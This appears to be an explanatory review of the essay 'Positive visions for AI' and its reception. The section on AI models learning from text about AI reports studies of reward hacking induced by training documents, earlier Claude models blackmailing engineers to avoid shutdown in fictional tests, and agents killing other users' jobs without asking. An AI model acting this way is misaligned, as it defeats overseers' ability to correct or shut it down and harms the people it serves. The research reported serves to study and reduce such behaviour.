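# "Positive visions for AI" by L Rudolf L and Florence Hinder

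## What is the essay, and why did its authors want a positive vision of AI?

*Positive visions for AI* is an essay about the good that artificial intelligence could do. Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, and Florence Hinder posted it on 23 July 2024 on their own blogs, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, and LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about the dangers of AI. They think that people who worry about AI should also describe the future they want. They sketch one that ranges from software that does paperwork to a world without scarcity.

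Laine came to the subject from research. According to his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he did safety research partly at MATS and now works on the technical staff of Thinking Machines, an AI company. In between, he co-founded Workshop Labs with Luke Drago, whose own MATS biography describes it as a research company that built AI models loyal to their users, so that people would not lose power to automation. Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines. Laine's later essays are darker and discuss what happens to ordinary people under labour-replacing AI, his term for AI that does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Hinder describes herself as a former co-founder of Thought Saver, a startup that tried to help people learn better and use what they learn to improve their decisions and wellbeing.

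The essay drew little attention. It has 27 points and four comments on LessWrong and 21 points on the EA Forum, where widely read posts get hundreds. One of the few people who replied thought the vision was still too timid. But the essay's complaint became common within two years, and its passing remark about AI models learning from what people write about AI anticipated a line of experiments.

A few terms recur in the argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work that people can do. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alignment means making an AI try to do what the people responsible for it want, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the authors' vision, life improves as coordination costs fall. These are the time and money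 people spend finding partners, negotiating, and monitoring and enforcing agreements. The vision ends in post-scarcity, in which everyone has the necessities of life without anyone having to work for them. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment from the state to everyone, would help to provide those necessities. People could then turn to self-actualisation, which means developing one's abilities for their own sake and is the top of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. When the authors quantify an effect, such as that of private tutoring, they use the standard deviation, a measure of spread that makes results from different studies comparable.

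### How the hopes shrank

Laine and Hinder observe that everyone who starts thinking about AI starts by thinking big. Alan Turing expected machines that would make humanity look feeble. The mathematician I. J. Good called AI the last invention humanity would ever need to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Laine and Hinder place at the start of the AI safety movement, and others on a mailing list called SL4 discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the settlement of the universe. They hoped to bring this about. As AI came closer, the visions became less ambitious.

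"Positive visions for AI" gives three causes for the lack of positive visions within AI safety. People who thought extinction was very likely focused entirely on preventing it. People in policy steered clear of anything that sounded like science fiction to avoid looking odd. Recent progress also drew researchers towards concrete machine-learning work and away from imagining the future.

Each of these explanations is plausible, but Laine and Hinder offer no evidence to show which mattered most, and that affects whether their essay can help. If people in policy had hopes for AI but kept quiet about them, an essay might help by making those hopes respectable again. But someone who rightly believes that the risk of extinction is high has good reason to neglect the upside for now, since no good future follows extinction. An argument about the size of the risk might sway that person more than a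 better picture of the upside would. Laine and Hinder don't make such an argument, and they themselves call the risk serious.

According to "Positive visions for AI", the AI companies had also lost sight of the large aims. DeepMind and OpenAI both began as long-shot attempts at AGI. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, described the plan as "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". By 2024, the essay says, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had absorbed DeepMind into its corporate machinery, and profit and products increasingly governed OpenAI.

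That left the optimism to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. "Positive visions for AI" agrees with the movement's central message that growth, innovation and energy matter a great deal and that almost nobody gives them enough weight. But it argues that e/acc talks about radical futures while imagining nothing beyond billion-dollar startups that sell generative AI. It also says the movement's members treat the usefulness of innovation as a law of nature rather than a robust trend, and so show little curiosity about exceptions, of which AI could be one. The essay would put human wellbeing at the centre, whereas e/acc puts the "thermodynamic will of the universe" there. It quotes the advice of e/acc's figurehead that since nobody can stop the acceleration, one might as well embrace it, and calls this hardly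 a humanist rallying cry.

### The danger of dwelling on danger

"Positive visions for AI" opens with the idea that attention to catastrophe may help to cause it, which is a reason to describe a good future instead. The essay's example is Oedipus, whose father ordered his death after a prophecy that the child would grow up to kill him. Oedipus survived, but because of the order he grew up in another family, so he didn't recognize his father when they met on a road years later, and killed him.

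The myth shows that a prophecy can cause its own fulfilment, but not that this is common. Many warnings help prevent what they predict. A flood warning that empties a valley, for example, saves people who would otherwise have died. The father in the myth also dooms himself by trying to escape the prophecy, so the closest parallel in AI would be a rash safety measure that backfires, and a hopeful essay does little to prevent that.

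Their modern example is better. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky, by then the most prominent person warning of AI catastrophe, got him interested in the field. So Yudkowsky's warnings may have helped lead Altman to build what they warned against. But this is a single anecdote, and it leaves out everyone the same warnings made more careful. It also gives no reason to prefer hopeful visions to warnings. Taken strictly, the argument is a reason to say nothing about immensely powerful AI, because if talking about it draws ambitious people to build it, talking about its wonders should draw them at least as strongly, as the early history of DeepMind suggests.

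Another worry is that people who think only about disaster may fail to work on good uses of AI. "Positive visions for AI" notes that some would even keep alignment research unpublished, for fear that it speeds up the building of unaligned AI. Many good uses don't need advocates, because companies will build something like an assistant that handles tax returns if customers will pay for it. The worry has more force for uses without an obvious buyer, such as AI that helps two hostile countries find a compromise. The example about unpublished research doesn't quite fit, because researchers who withhold results are weighing one effect of publication against another, and they could do that even with a very clear idea of the future they want.

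### Do AI models learn from what people write about AI?

The authors' remaining worry about gloomy talk, which they cover in one sentence, is that stories of murderous machines might help to produce such machines. They write that AI models increasingly know they are AIs and predict how to act from training data that includes everything people write about AI. In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner gave this idea the name that stuck, self-fulfilling misalignment.

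Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous sample of writing. This stage often ends with training on selected material, known as midtraining. In post-training, developers teach the model to behave as an assistant and to solve problems. The worry holds only if descriptions of AI in the pretraining text change how the model behaves and post-training does not remove that change.

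There is good evidence for the first half. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by violating its intent. The researchers generated one set of documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and another describing it as never doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. In the largest model, further training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as deception, but left weak traces of the milder ones. The experiment also used a lot of text on a single topic, between 92 and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

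Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and saw about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For a second, the team removed almost all discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus roughly 1% of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose the bad action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's. The team then asked each model two-choice questions. One, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, asked the model to design its successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The team wrote synthetic documents for the questions drawn from articles but not for those drawn from textbooks,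 so the textbook questions test whether the documents affect answers to questions they didn't cover.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned answers far more than removing bad ones did. The effect of the removal is also hard to interpret, because the filter took out nearly all writing about AI, including positive and neutral writing. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, while the model trained on ordinary text still gave them 34% of the time. The added documents lowered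 scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

There was less support for the pessimistic half of the hypothesis, that worried writing about AI makes models worse. After post-training, the model that had seen extra documents about bad AIs was *less* misaligned than the one that had not, possibly because familiarity with bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. The increase in misalignment did last when the researchers added such documents only near the end of training, so the question remains open. But these results don't show that worried writing spread throughout the training data makes a finished model worse.

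In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and followed them with the kind of reasoning training that commercial models get. The results, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, were mostly negative. On questions close to the added text, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic chats, documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs had much the same effect, and both left the model at least as well aligned as one trained without them. When the models acted as agents, the average differences disappeared. The researchers suspect that the documents worked by making alignment more salient, however the AIs in them behaved. They used 340 million tokens, which may be too few, and left out safety training to isolate the effect.

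Anthropic's own results point the other way. In tests with fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, in one case up to 96% of the time. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to pretraining. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what science fiction suggests an AI would do next. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none written with blackmail in mind, significantly reduced the misbehaviour. A larger set, which combined such stories with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that models that started out better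 behaved kept that advantage through later reinforcement learning, and that the company's methods still cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour.

The two companies' findings are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI used another team's scenarios and then trained for ability alone, whereas Anthropic used documents about its own model's character and then trained towards the same values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models with identical alignment training adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The effects of early text seem to last when later training agrees with it, but may fade quickly when later training is about something else. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the benefit of documents about compassion vanished after 5,000 samples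 of unrelated training.

Anthropic said publicly that it believed the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, drew a moral from this statement that Laine and Hinder would recognise, that the social return to a positive world view has never been higher. A critical post, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, objects that the research is only vaguely related to Anthropic's claim ("hyperstition" is a name for ideas that make themselves true). The objection is fair up to a point. Blackmail fell when good stories were added, which shows that text can change the behaviour, but showing that bad stories caused it would require removing them. Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives a *user* careful advice about an ethical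 dilemma worked better than stories did.

The characters don't have to be machines, either. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful person slips harmful advice into the conversation after being insulted. The model then did the same in 16% of its chats with rude users and in none with polite ones. It picked up traits most readily from characters who resembled an AI assistant, for instance by being helpful. This training was far more concentrated than exposure to scattered web pages, but the result suggests that "everything we write about AI" is too narrow a description of what shapes a model.

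It is less clear what a writer should do about this. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the EA Forum, cites Hu and colleagues' result as a reason to publish fewer descriptions of how AI could go wrong. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees. Its post *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, online by September 2025, replies that post-training matters more than pretraining, that one more text makes very little difference, and that companies can clean their data if the effect proves serious. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise proposes filtering "AI doom" text out of the training data. Later experiments have weakened the point about post-training without refuting it, but the other two stand. One essay is very little text compared with the roughly five billion tokens of synthetic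 text that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining, which is equivalent to hundreds of thousands of essays as long as Laine and Hinder's.

The kind of text also matters. Tice and colleagues had success with dense accounts of an AI that faces a temptation, often considers the wrong action, and chooses the right one. They also tried classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, and these did much worse. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron describes a collection of 5,000 such novels, generated by AI so that laboratories could test the idea. Laine and Hinder described a prosperous world but said little about how an AI should act under pressure, so their essay is even less like the material that helped. They were right that models learn from writing about AI, and early to see it, but fixing the problem is mainly up to the people who choose the training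 data.

### A target to aim at

The authors' last reason is that a culture draws strength from a story about where it is heading, and that people can only work together on a good future if they share an attractive picture of it. This is probably the essay's real motive, and it is the hardest of their reasons to test. It assumes that a shared vision produces cooperation, and that people who want very different lives could share one. Their own remarks on e/acc suggest that having a story isn't enough, because that movement has a story and plenty of enthusiasm, yet they think it is heading somewhere inhuman. A culture also needs a good goal, and people disagree about which goals are good.

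Others have since made similar complaints, including the literary scholar Ted Underwood in July 2025 and an essay on the site of the security expert Bruce Schneier. The same concern lies behind a storytelling programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. By May 2026 the idea had reached technical research. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls on developers to deliberately add training material that helps people to thrive, as well as removing bad data. Clark, who summarised the paper in his newsletter, lists contributors from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and quotes their aim of AI that remains safe and also actively supports "human and ecological flourishing".

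However, they disagree with Laine and Hinder about a single story. Their definition requires flourishing to be pluralistic and users to define it for themselves. They also want training data to draw on the ethics of many cultures, so that models don't just absorb the median opinion of AI researchers in San Francisco.

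## What does the essay expect AI to do for people, and how far has it come true?

Laine and Hinder begin with uses of AI close to those of 2024 and move on to more distant ones. Four of the benefits they expect are concrete enough to compare with what has happened since: AI would do the dull work, make agreements easier to reach, give everyone good advice and teaching, and speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself.

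### Dull work

Laine and Hinder want people to be able to tell an AI to handle their taxes, parcel returns and other paperwork. The AI would check with them only when it needed a decision or couldn't tell what they preferred. Many executives already have an assistant who works like this, and with AI everybody would have one.

That product now exists in OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which are agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things on its own initiative, through the accounts its user has connected. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and in December extended them to those paying $20. It tests its agents on errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists, and these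 are close to the essay's examples. On the harder errands, its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra.

The low price may not last, since Dots need a lot of computing power and OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Users also give up some privacy, because Muse and Dots can read their emails, logins and calendars, as Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. An executive's assistant can see the same information, but doesn't work for a company that holds it for millions of other people too.

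The automation of housework has progressed more slowly. Laine and Hinder conceded that robotics was bad in 2024, but they saw no fundamental obstacle to improving it. They thought it needed a lot of engineering and data collection, which AI could help with. One of the first humanoid robots for the home, 1X's NEO, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. Its hands can sense touch and control their grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. In October 2026, the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* that a person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling NEO, so a household that buys one still relies partly on human labour.

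Laine and Hinder questioned this benefit themselves because they thought AI might take over meaningful work before mundane work. In 2024, it was already making art but couldn't yet manage an inbox. They also imagined a period in which AI was smarter than people but robots lagged behind, making people's manual work worth more than their intellectual work. By late 2026, AI could do much of the paperwork, but it was also doing work that people love.

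Mathematics is the clearest case. Between May and October 2026, AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, solved the Navier–Stokes problem and produced hundreds of other results. In the last weeks of that period, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. That question didn't mention AI, though the rest of the survey did. The survey spread through departments and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check. However, nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI released its largest batch of results on 6 October.

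The written answers complicate the essay's division between dull and meaningful work. One respondent might leave because the "maximum AI" version of mathematics is less enjoyable. Another recalled that their first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed done. AI could do that calculation now, but doing it gave the respondent a research project and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. Some dull work teaches people how to do meaningful work, and they lose that apprenticeship if an assistant does all of it.

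### Cheaper agreements

Laine and Hinder expect coordination to become much easier once AI agents can negotiate with one another. In a job search, for example, no applicant can read every vacancy and no employer can consider every person in the world, but their AIs could search all of them and then negotiate in detail. Because Google, Uber, Amazon and Facebook all sell coordination of some kind, Laine and Hinder reason that easier matching should be worth at least as much as those platforms.

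The most encouraging test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then haggled on their behalf for a week without human intervention, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. At a little over $20 each, few of these deals would have been worth an evening of haggling, so this is the kind of trade that doesn't happen when coordination takes too much effort. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

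But some agents negotiated better than others. In two parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The people in these runs were also colleagues with little reason to cheat each other, whereas in a labour market a large employer could buy a better agent than its workers had.

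Agents also have trouble choosing between offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the best possible outcome, but only when search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, and replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. An employer's agent with this bias would hire the first applicant to reply, which defeats the purpose of searching the whole world. The experiment dates from October 2025, so newer models may be less biased.

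Another hope in the essay is that AI could let people fit less neatly into roles. Large organisations sort people into departments and professions partly because a recruiter or a chief executive can't keep track of anything subtler. Friends and close colleagues treat each other with far more nuance, and AI might extend that to thousands of strangers. The little direct evidence on this isn't very encouraging. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), customers chose among experts who knew more than they did. More AI agents than humans took part in the market, but the agents' trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers. Nuance also requires knowing a person well. In Project Deal, after an interview of under ten minutes, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

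The deals so far have each had two sides, but many of the arrangements that waste people's time involve a group sharing something scarce, and here the evidence is worse for the essay. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. It tested five leading models on 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing the last slots before a software release, patients sharing a full clinic calendar, and groups of friends or travellers sharing a food order or booking. The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings. The clinic results are the share of urgent patients seen on time without leaving another patient stranded, and the others are a share of the best achievable outcome.

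| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as an early meal to fit a medication schedule, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The teams' agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often paid before reading it. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, a growing share of agents did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often killed or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

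These failures look fixable. When the ordering system refused payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded on a second run, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. With stricter booking instructions, the clinic teams did better than the single agent, reaching 95% with Opus 5. Paliskara and colleagues also compare AI with AI, so they don't show that people with telephones would have done better. Their results are evidence against a more specific expectation, that giving everyone an agent and letting the agents talk is enough.

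The gains the essay expects depend on rules for dividing resources among AI agents, and someone still has to write those rules. Agents that think alike can coordinate badly even with good information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents that all saw the same record of past successes left capacity unused, in five different models. Giving each agent a different number, instead of giving all nine the same one, reduced the waste. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists existing standards that let agents reach a resource, pay for it and prove who they are, but finds none that settles who gets the resource when many agents want it. Economists have designed auctions and matching schemes for this problem for decades, so the gap is probably temporary.

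### Could a good forecast prevent a war?

Laine and Hinder also apply the idea to states. Two countries in a dispute over land could have AI agents search for the best compromise and simulate a war to learn how it would end. They argue that much conflict happens because two sides disagree about who would win and find out by fighting.

Such disagreement can make a deal impossible. Suppose the land is worth 100 and a war would cost each country 5. If each country thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 60 − 5 = 55 from fighting and will accept no less in a deal. The two demands add up to 110, so no split works. Now suppose both accept a simulation that gives one country a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%. The stronger country still demands 55, but the weaker one now expects only 40 − 5 = 35 from fighting. Their demands add up to 90, which leaves 10 to share, the combined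 cost of the war. Any split that gives the stronger country between 55 and 65 is better for both than fighting.

The model comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) proves that when war destroys lives and resources, the prize is divisible and neither side likes to gamble, some deal always exists that both would prefer to war. Conflicting forecasts are part of his explanation for why they sometimes fight anyway, so the essay has identified a real cause of war. Fearon then asks why rational leaders would keep conflicting forecasts when they could share what they know.

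Rivals often have good reason not to share what they know about their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining their plan of attack might have ruined it. A simulation has the same problem, because its accuracy depends on the secrets each side provides, and each side gains from exaggerating its strength. An AI that both sides trusted to keep those secrets could reduce the risk of leaks, but it would still need some way to detect lies.

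Fearon's other explanation applies even if the forecast is perfect and both sides accept it. Suppose striking first gives an advantage. The stronger country wins 70% of the time if it attacks first, but only 50% if its rival does. Attacking first would then give the stronger country an expected 70 − 5 = 65 and the weaker country 50 − 5 = 45. To remove both temptations, a deal would have to give them 110 in total, but there is only 100 to divide. Both would be better off with a deal that someone enforced, but no court or police force has power over them, so neither can trust the other to keep its promise.

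Shifts in power cause a similar problem. A rising country can promise to stay moderate, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Powell (2006), who extended Fearon's work, argues that large, rapid shifts in power are a common cause of several such problems. If AI makes some states much stronger within a few years, it could create the kind of shift that makes deals fail, even as it improves the forecasts.

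Laine and Hinder say their proposal needs easy negotiation, simulation and enforcement. They expect AI to help with all three but don't explain how it would help with enforcement. AI could make surprise attacks harder, for instance by spotting troop movements in satellite images. That would reduce the advantage of striking first and make a deal possible again, but AI can't by itself penalize a side for breaking the deal.

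### Advisers and tutors

Laine and Hinder's argument for spreading intelligence starts from the ideas that intelligence is good for people and that AI turns energy into intelligence. They compare this with machines that gave weak people the benefits of strength. Part of the value of intelligence comes from having more of it than one's rivals, which not everyone can do, but anyone can benefit from better decisions.

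"Positive visions for AI" cites a study in which one standard deviation more intelligence goes with 11% higher odds of being happy. That is a smaller benefit than it sounds. Someone with a 50% chance of being happy has odds of 1 to 1, and raising those by 11% gives 1.11 to 1, or a chance of about 52.6%. The link may partly reflect schooling or income. The study also concerns people's own intelligence, so it doesn't show how consulting something intelligent affects a person.

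Laine and Hinder imagine AI spreading its benefits by giving everyone expert advice, of a kind that might let even a nearly senile president make decent decisions. They add that AI advisers might be more *verifiably* smart than human ones, since non-experts find it hard to tell which experts are good. Project Deal gives reason to doubt that users will notice the difference. Its participants rated the fairness of deals by the strong model and the weak one almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had both models in different runs, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Published tests can show which model is better overall, but people may not notice that their own adviser is costing them money, and so have little reason to switch. Young mathematicians already see a gap opening in access to AI. In the survey by Brandenberger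 and colleagues, 62% of those who use a paid AI subscription pay for it themselves, and one respondent feared a "class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't.

The other way is teaching. "Positive visions for AI" puts the effect of one-to-one human tutoring at two standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 98% of an ordinary class, and says that AI matching this would be a big deal. The figure comes from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), which relied on small experiments by two of his doctoral students in which pupils studied a short topic for about three weeks. Those with tutors also took regular tests and had their mistakes corrected until they had mastered each step. Ordinary-sized classes that got the tests and corrections without the tutors gained about one standard deviation, so the tutors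 don't account for the whole effect.

Later reviews found much smaller gains from tutoring. *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2011) put the effect of human tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) averaged 96 studies and got 0.37, which moves the average pupil to about the 64th percentile. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials. In the studies most like the large programmes that American schools might run, the effects were only a third to a half of the overall average. Tutoring is still one of the better things a school can do, but an AI that equalled a good human tutor would probably produce only a fraction of the gain the essay mentions.

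Software came close to matching human tutors long before chatbots existed. VanLehn also reviewed computer tutors that followed each step of a pupil's work, and put their effect at 0.76 standard deviations, almost the same as that of human tutors. But specialists built each program for a particular subject and designed it to make the pupil do the work. A chatbot can discuss any subject, and can also do the pupil's work for them.

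That matters because Bloom's pupils had a tutor who kept them working and didn't let them move on too early. A student alone with an AI can stop working or ask it for the answer. Even one of the young mathematicians, who are training to be researchers, admitted to using AI to prove technical steps more often than they would like.

### AI that improves AI

Laine and Hinder think most of AI's long-run value will come from its effect on other technology. The printing press helped inventors by spreading knowledge, but AI could invent things itself, including better AI.

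"Positive visions for AI" sets this against a simple account of how humanity got rich. People had ideas, ideas created wealth, wealth bought food, and food supported more people, who had more ideas. But countries no longer have more children as they get richer, and the world's population will probably be shrinking by the end of the century. With fewer people to have ideas, innovation could slow. AI could provide a replacement loop, in which wealth pays for energy, energy runs more AIs, and the AIs have ideas that create wealth. The essay states that this would raise living standards only while the loop stayed tied to the human economy.

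The essay's link from AIs to ideas has come true most dramatically, in the mathematical results of 2026. Large numbers of OpenAI's agents worked together to produce the Navier–Stokes result, so agents can evidently coordinate when they share a goal and don't represent users who want different things.

The evidence that AI improves AI is less direct. AI research consists largely of writing and running software, and AI now writes a lot of software. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that by the end of 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would alone write more than 20% of the public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But that figure covers all kinds of software and doesn't measure how much AI has sped up AI research.

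Turning ideas into wealth is harder, because speeding up one stage of research doesn't speed up the others. If thinking up a hypothesis takes a third of a project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes two-thirds as long as before. Drug developers, for example, still have to test new drugs in patients. In mathematics, computers can check some finished proofs, but people still have to review and understand the results. The strain on reviewers was among the worries that the young mathematicians shared most widely, whatever they thought of AI in general.

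The wealth that AIs' ideas create does not yet cover the cost of running more AIs. OpenAI's expected cash burn means that investors are still covering much of that cost, in the hope that the ideas will create enough wealth later.

Laine and Hinder warn about this benefit but not the others. Like nuclear reactions and epidemics, it is a feedback loop that can get out of control. In 2024 they thought it was at best extremely unclear whether anyone could control AIs that improve themselves, and they urged great caution in using AI to improve AI. An AI company that lets a coding agent work on its next model has already begun to do this.

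## Would people live well in a world of plenty?

Laine and Hinder expect people to live better if AI makes the world much richer. In their comparison of 142 countries, average life satisfaction has a correlation of 0.79 with income per person and 0.74 with energy use per person. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.) Every country with high average satisfaction also has high income and energy use per person. Laine and Hinder rely mostly on examples to address the harder question of whether people would stay happy once machines did all the necessary work.

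### Wealth, energy and happiness

Both correlations use logarithmic scales, on which equal steps multiply a quantity by the same factor. A rise from $1,000 to $2,000 a year is therefore associated with the same gain in satisfaction as a rise from $50,000 to $100,000, which is fifty times larger in dollars. Growth still helps rich countries, but they need far more additional income for the same gain in happiness.

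Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, reports that doubling a person's income goes with about 0.3 points more wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10, other things equal, in surveys from more than 150 countries. Going from $1,000 to $64,000 takes six doublings, so it should add a little under two points. The gap between rich and poor countries is wider. In a chart from Our World in Data's *People in richer countries tend to say they are more satisfied*, countries such as Afghanistan and Burundi score roughly 2 to 4, and Finland and Norway roughly 7 to 8. Rich countries probably have other advantages, such as peace and trustworthy institutions. Wealth helps to pay for some of these, but comparing countries can't separate the effect of wealth from theirs.

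It also can't show what happens as a country grows. Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* describes the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people and richer countries are happier, but over the long run, countries that grow faster don't gain happiness faster. One possible reason is that people compare themselves with their neighbours. If so, a pay rise makes someone happier by putting them ahead of others, which can't happen for everyone at once.

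Other economists dispute the finding. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, found that happiness rose with growth within countries, and found no income beyond which more money stopped helping. Founders Pledge reran Easterlin's analysis in *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* and found that the paradox largely disappeared when one more country counted as a "transition" economy. A result that depends on how researchers classify one country is weak evidence that growth is useless. Still, Laine and Hinder needed to address this dispute rather than simply expect the trend to continue.

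Income and energy use are related to each other, so they can't be treated as independent causes of satisfaction. Squaring each one's correlation with satisfaction gives the share of the variation in satisfaction associated with it, which is 62% for income and 55% for energy use. If the two were unrelated, these shares would add up to 117%, which is impossible, so at least some of the variation associated with energy use must also be associated with income. Laine and Hinder's chart also shows no poor countries with high energy use.

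Their historical evidence is better, because it follows societies over time. Before the industrial revolution, human wellbeing seemed to stagnate, fluctuate or improve very slowly. Afterwards, every related measure for which they could find good long-run data rose sharply. The data can't include life satisfaction, which nobody surveyed before the twentieth century. They also start when hunger and early death were common, so they are better evidence about escaping poverty than about going from comfort to abundance.

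In a footnote, Laine and Hinder acknowledge that rich countries increasingly grow without using much more energy, partly because services make up more of their economies and machines waste less. They reply that greater efficiency amounts to having more energy, since people can do more if the energy that once cooked one meal now cooks two. They add that efficiency has physical limits and that cheaper cooking may lead people to cook more. This is sensible, but it implies that people benefit from the meals rather than from the energy itself.

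### Life after work

Laine and Hinder use Maslow's hierarchy to picture life without necessary work. In the hierarchy, people mostly have to satisfy one level of need before they can concentrate on the next, from food and shelter through safety, belonging and esteem to self-actualisation. Transformative AI and a UBI, if states paid one, would provide the necessities. People could then spend their time on those they love, a craft, art or sport.

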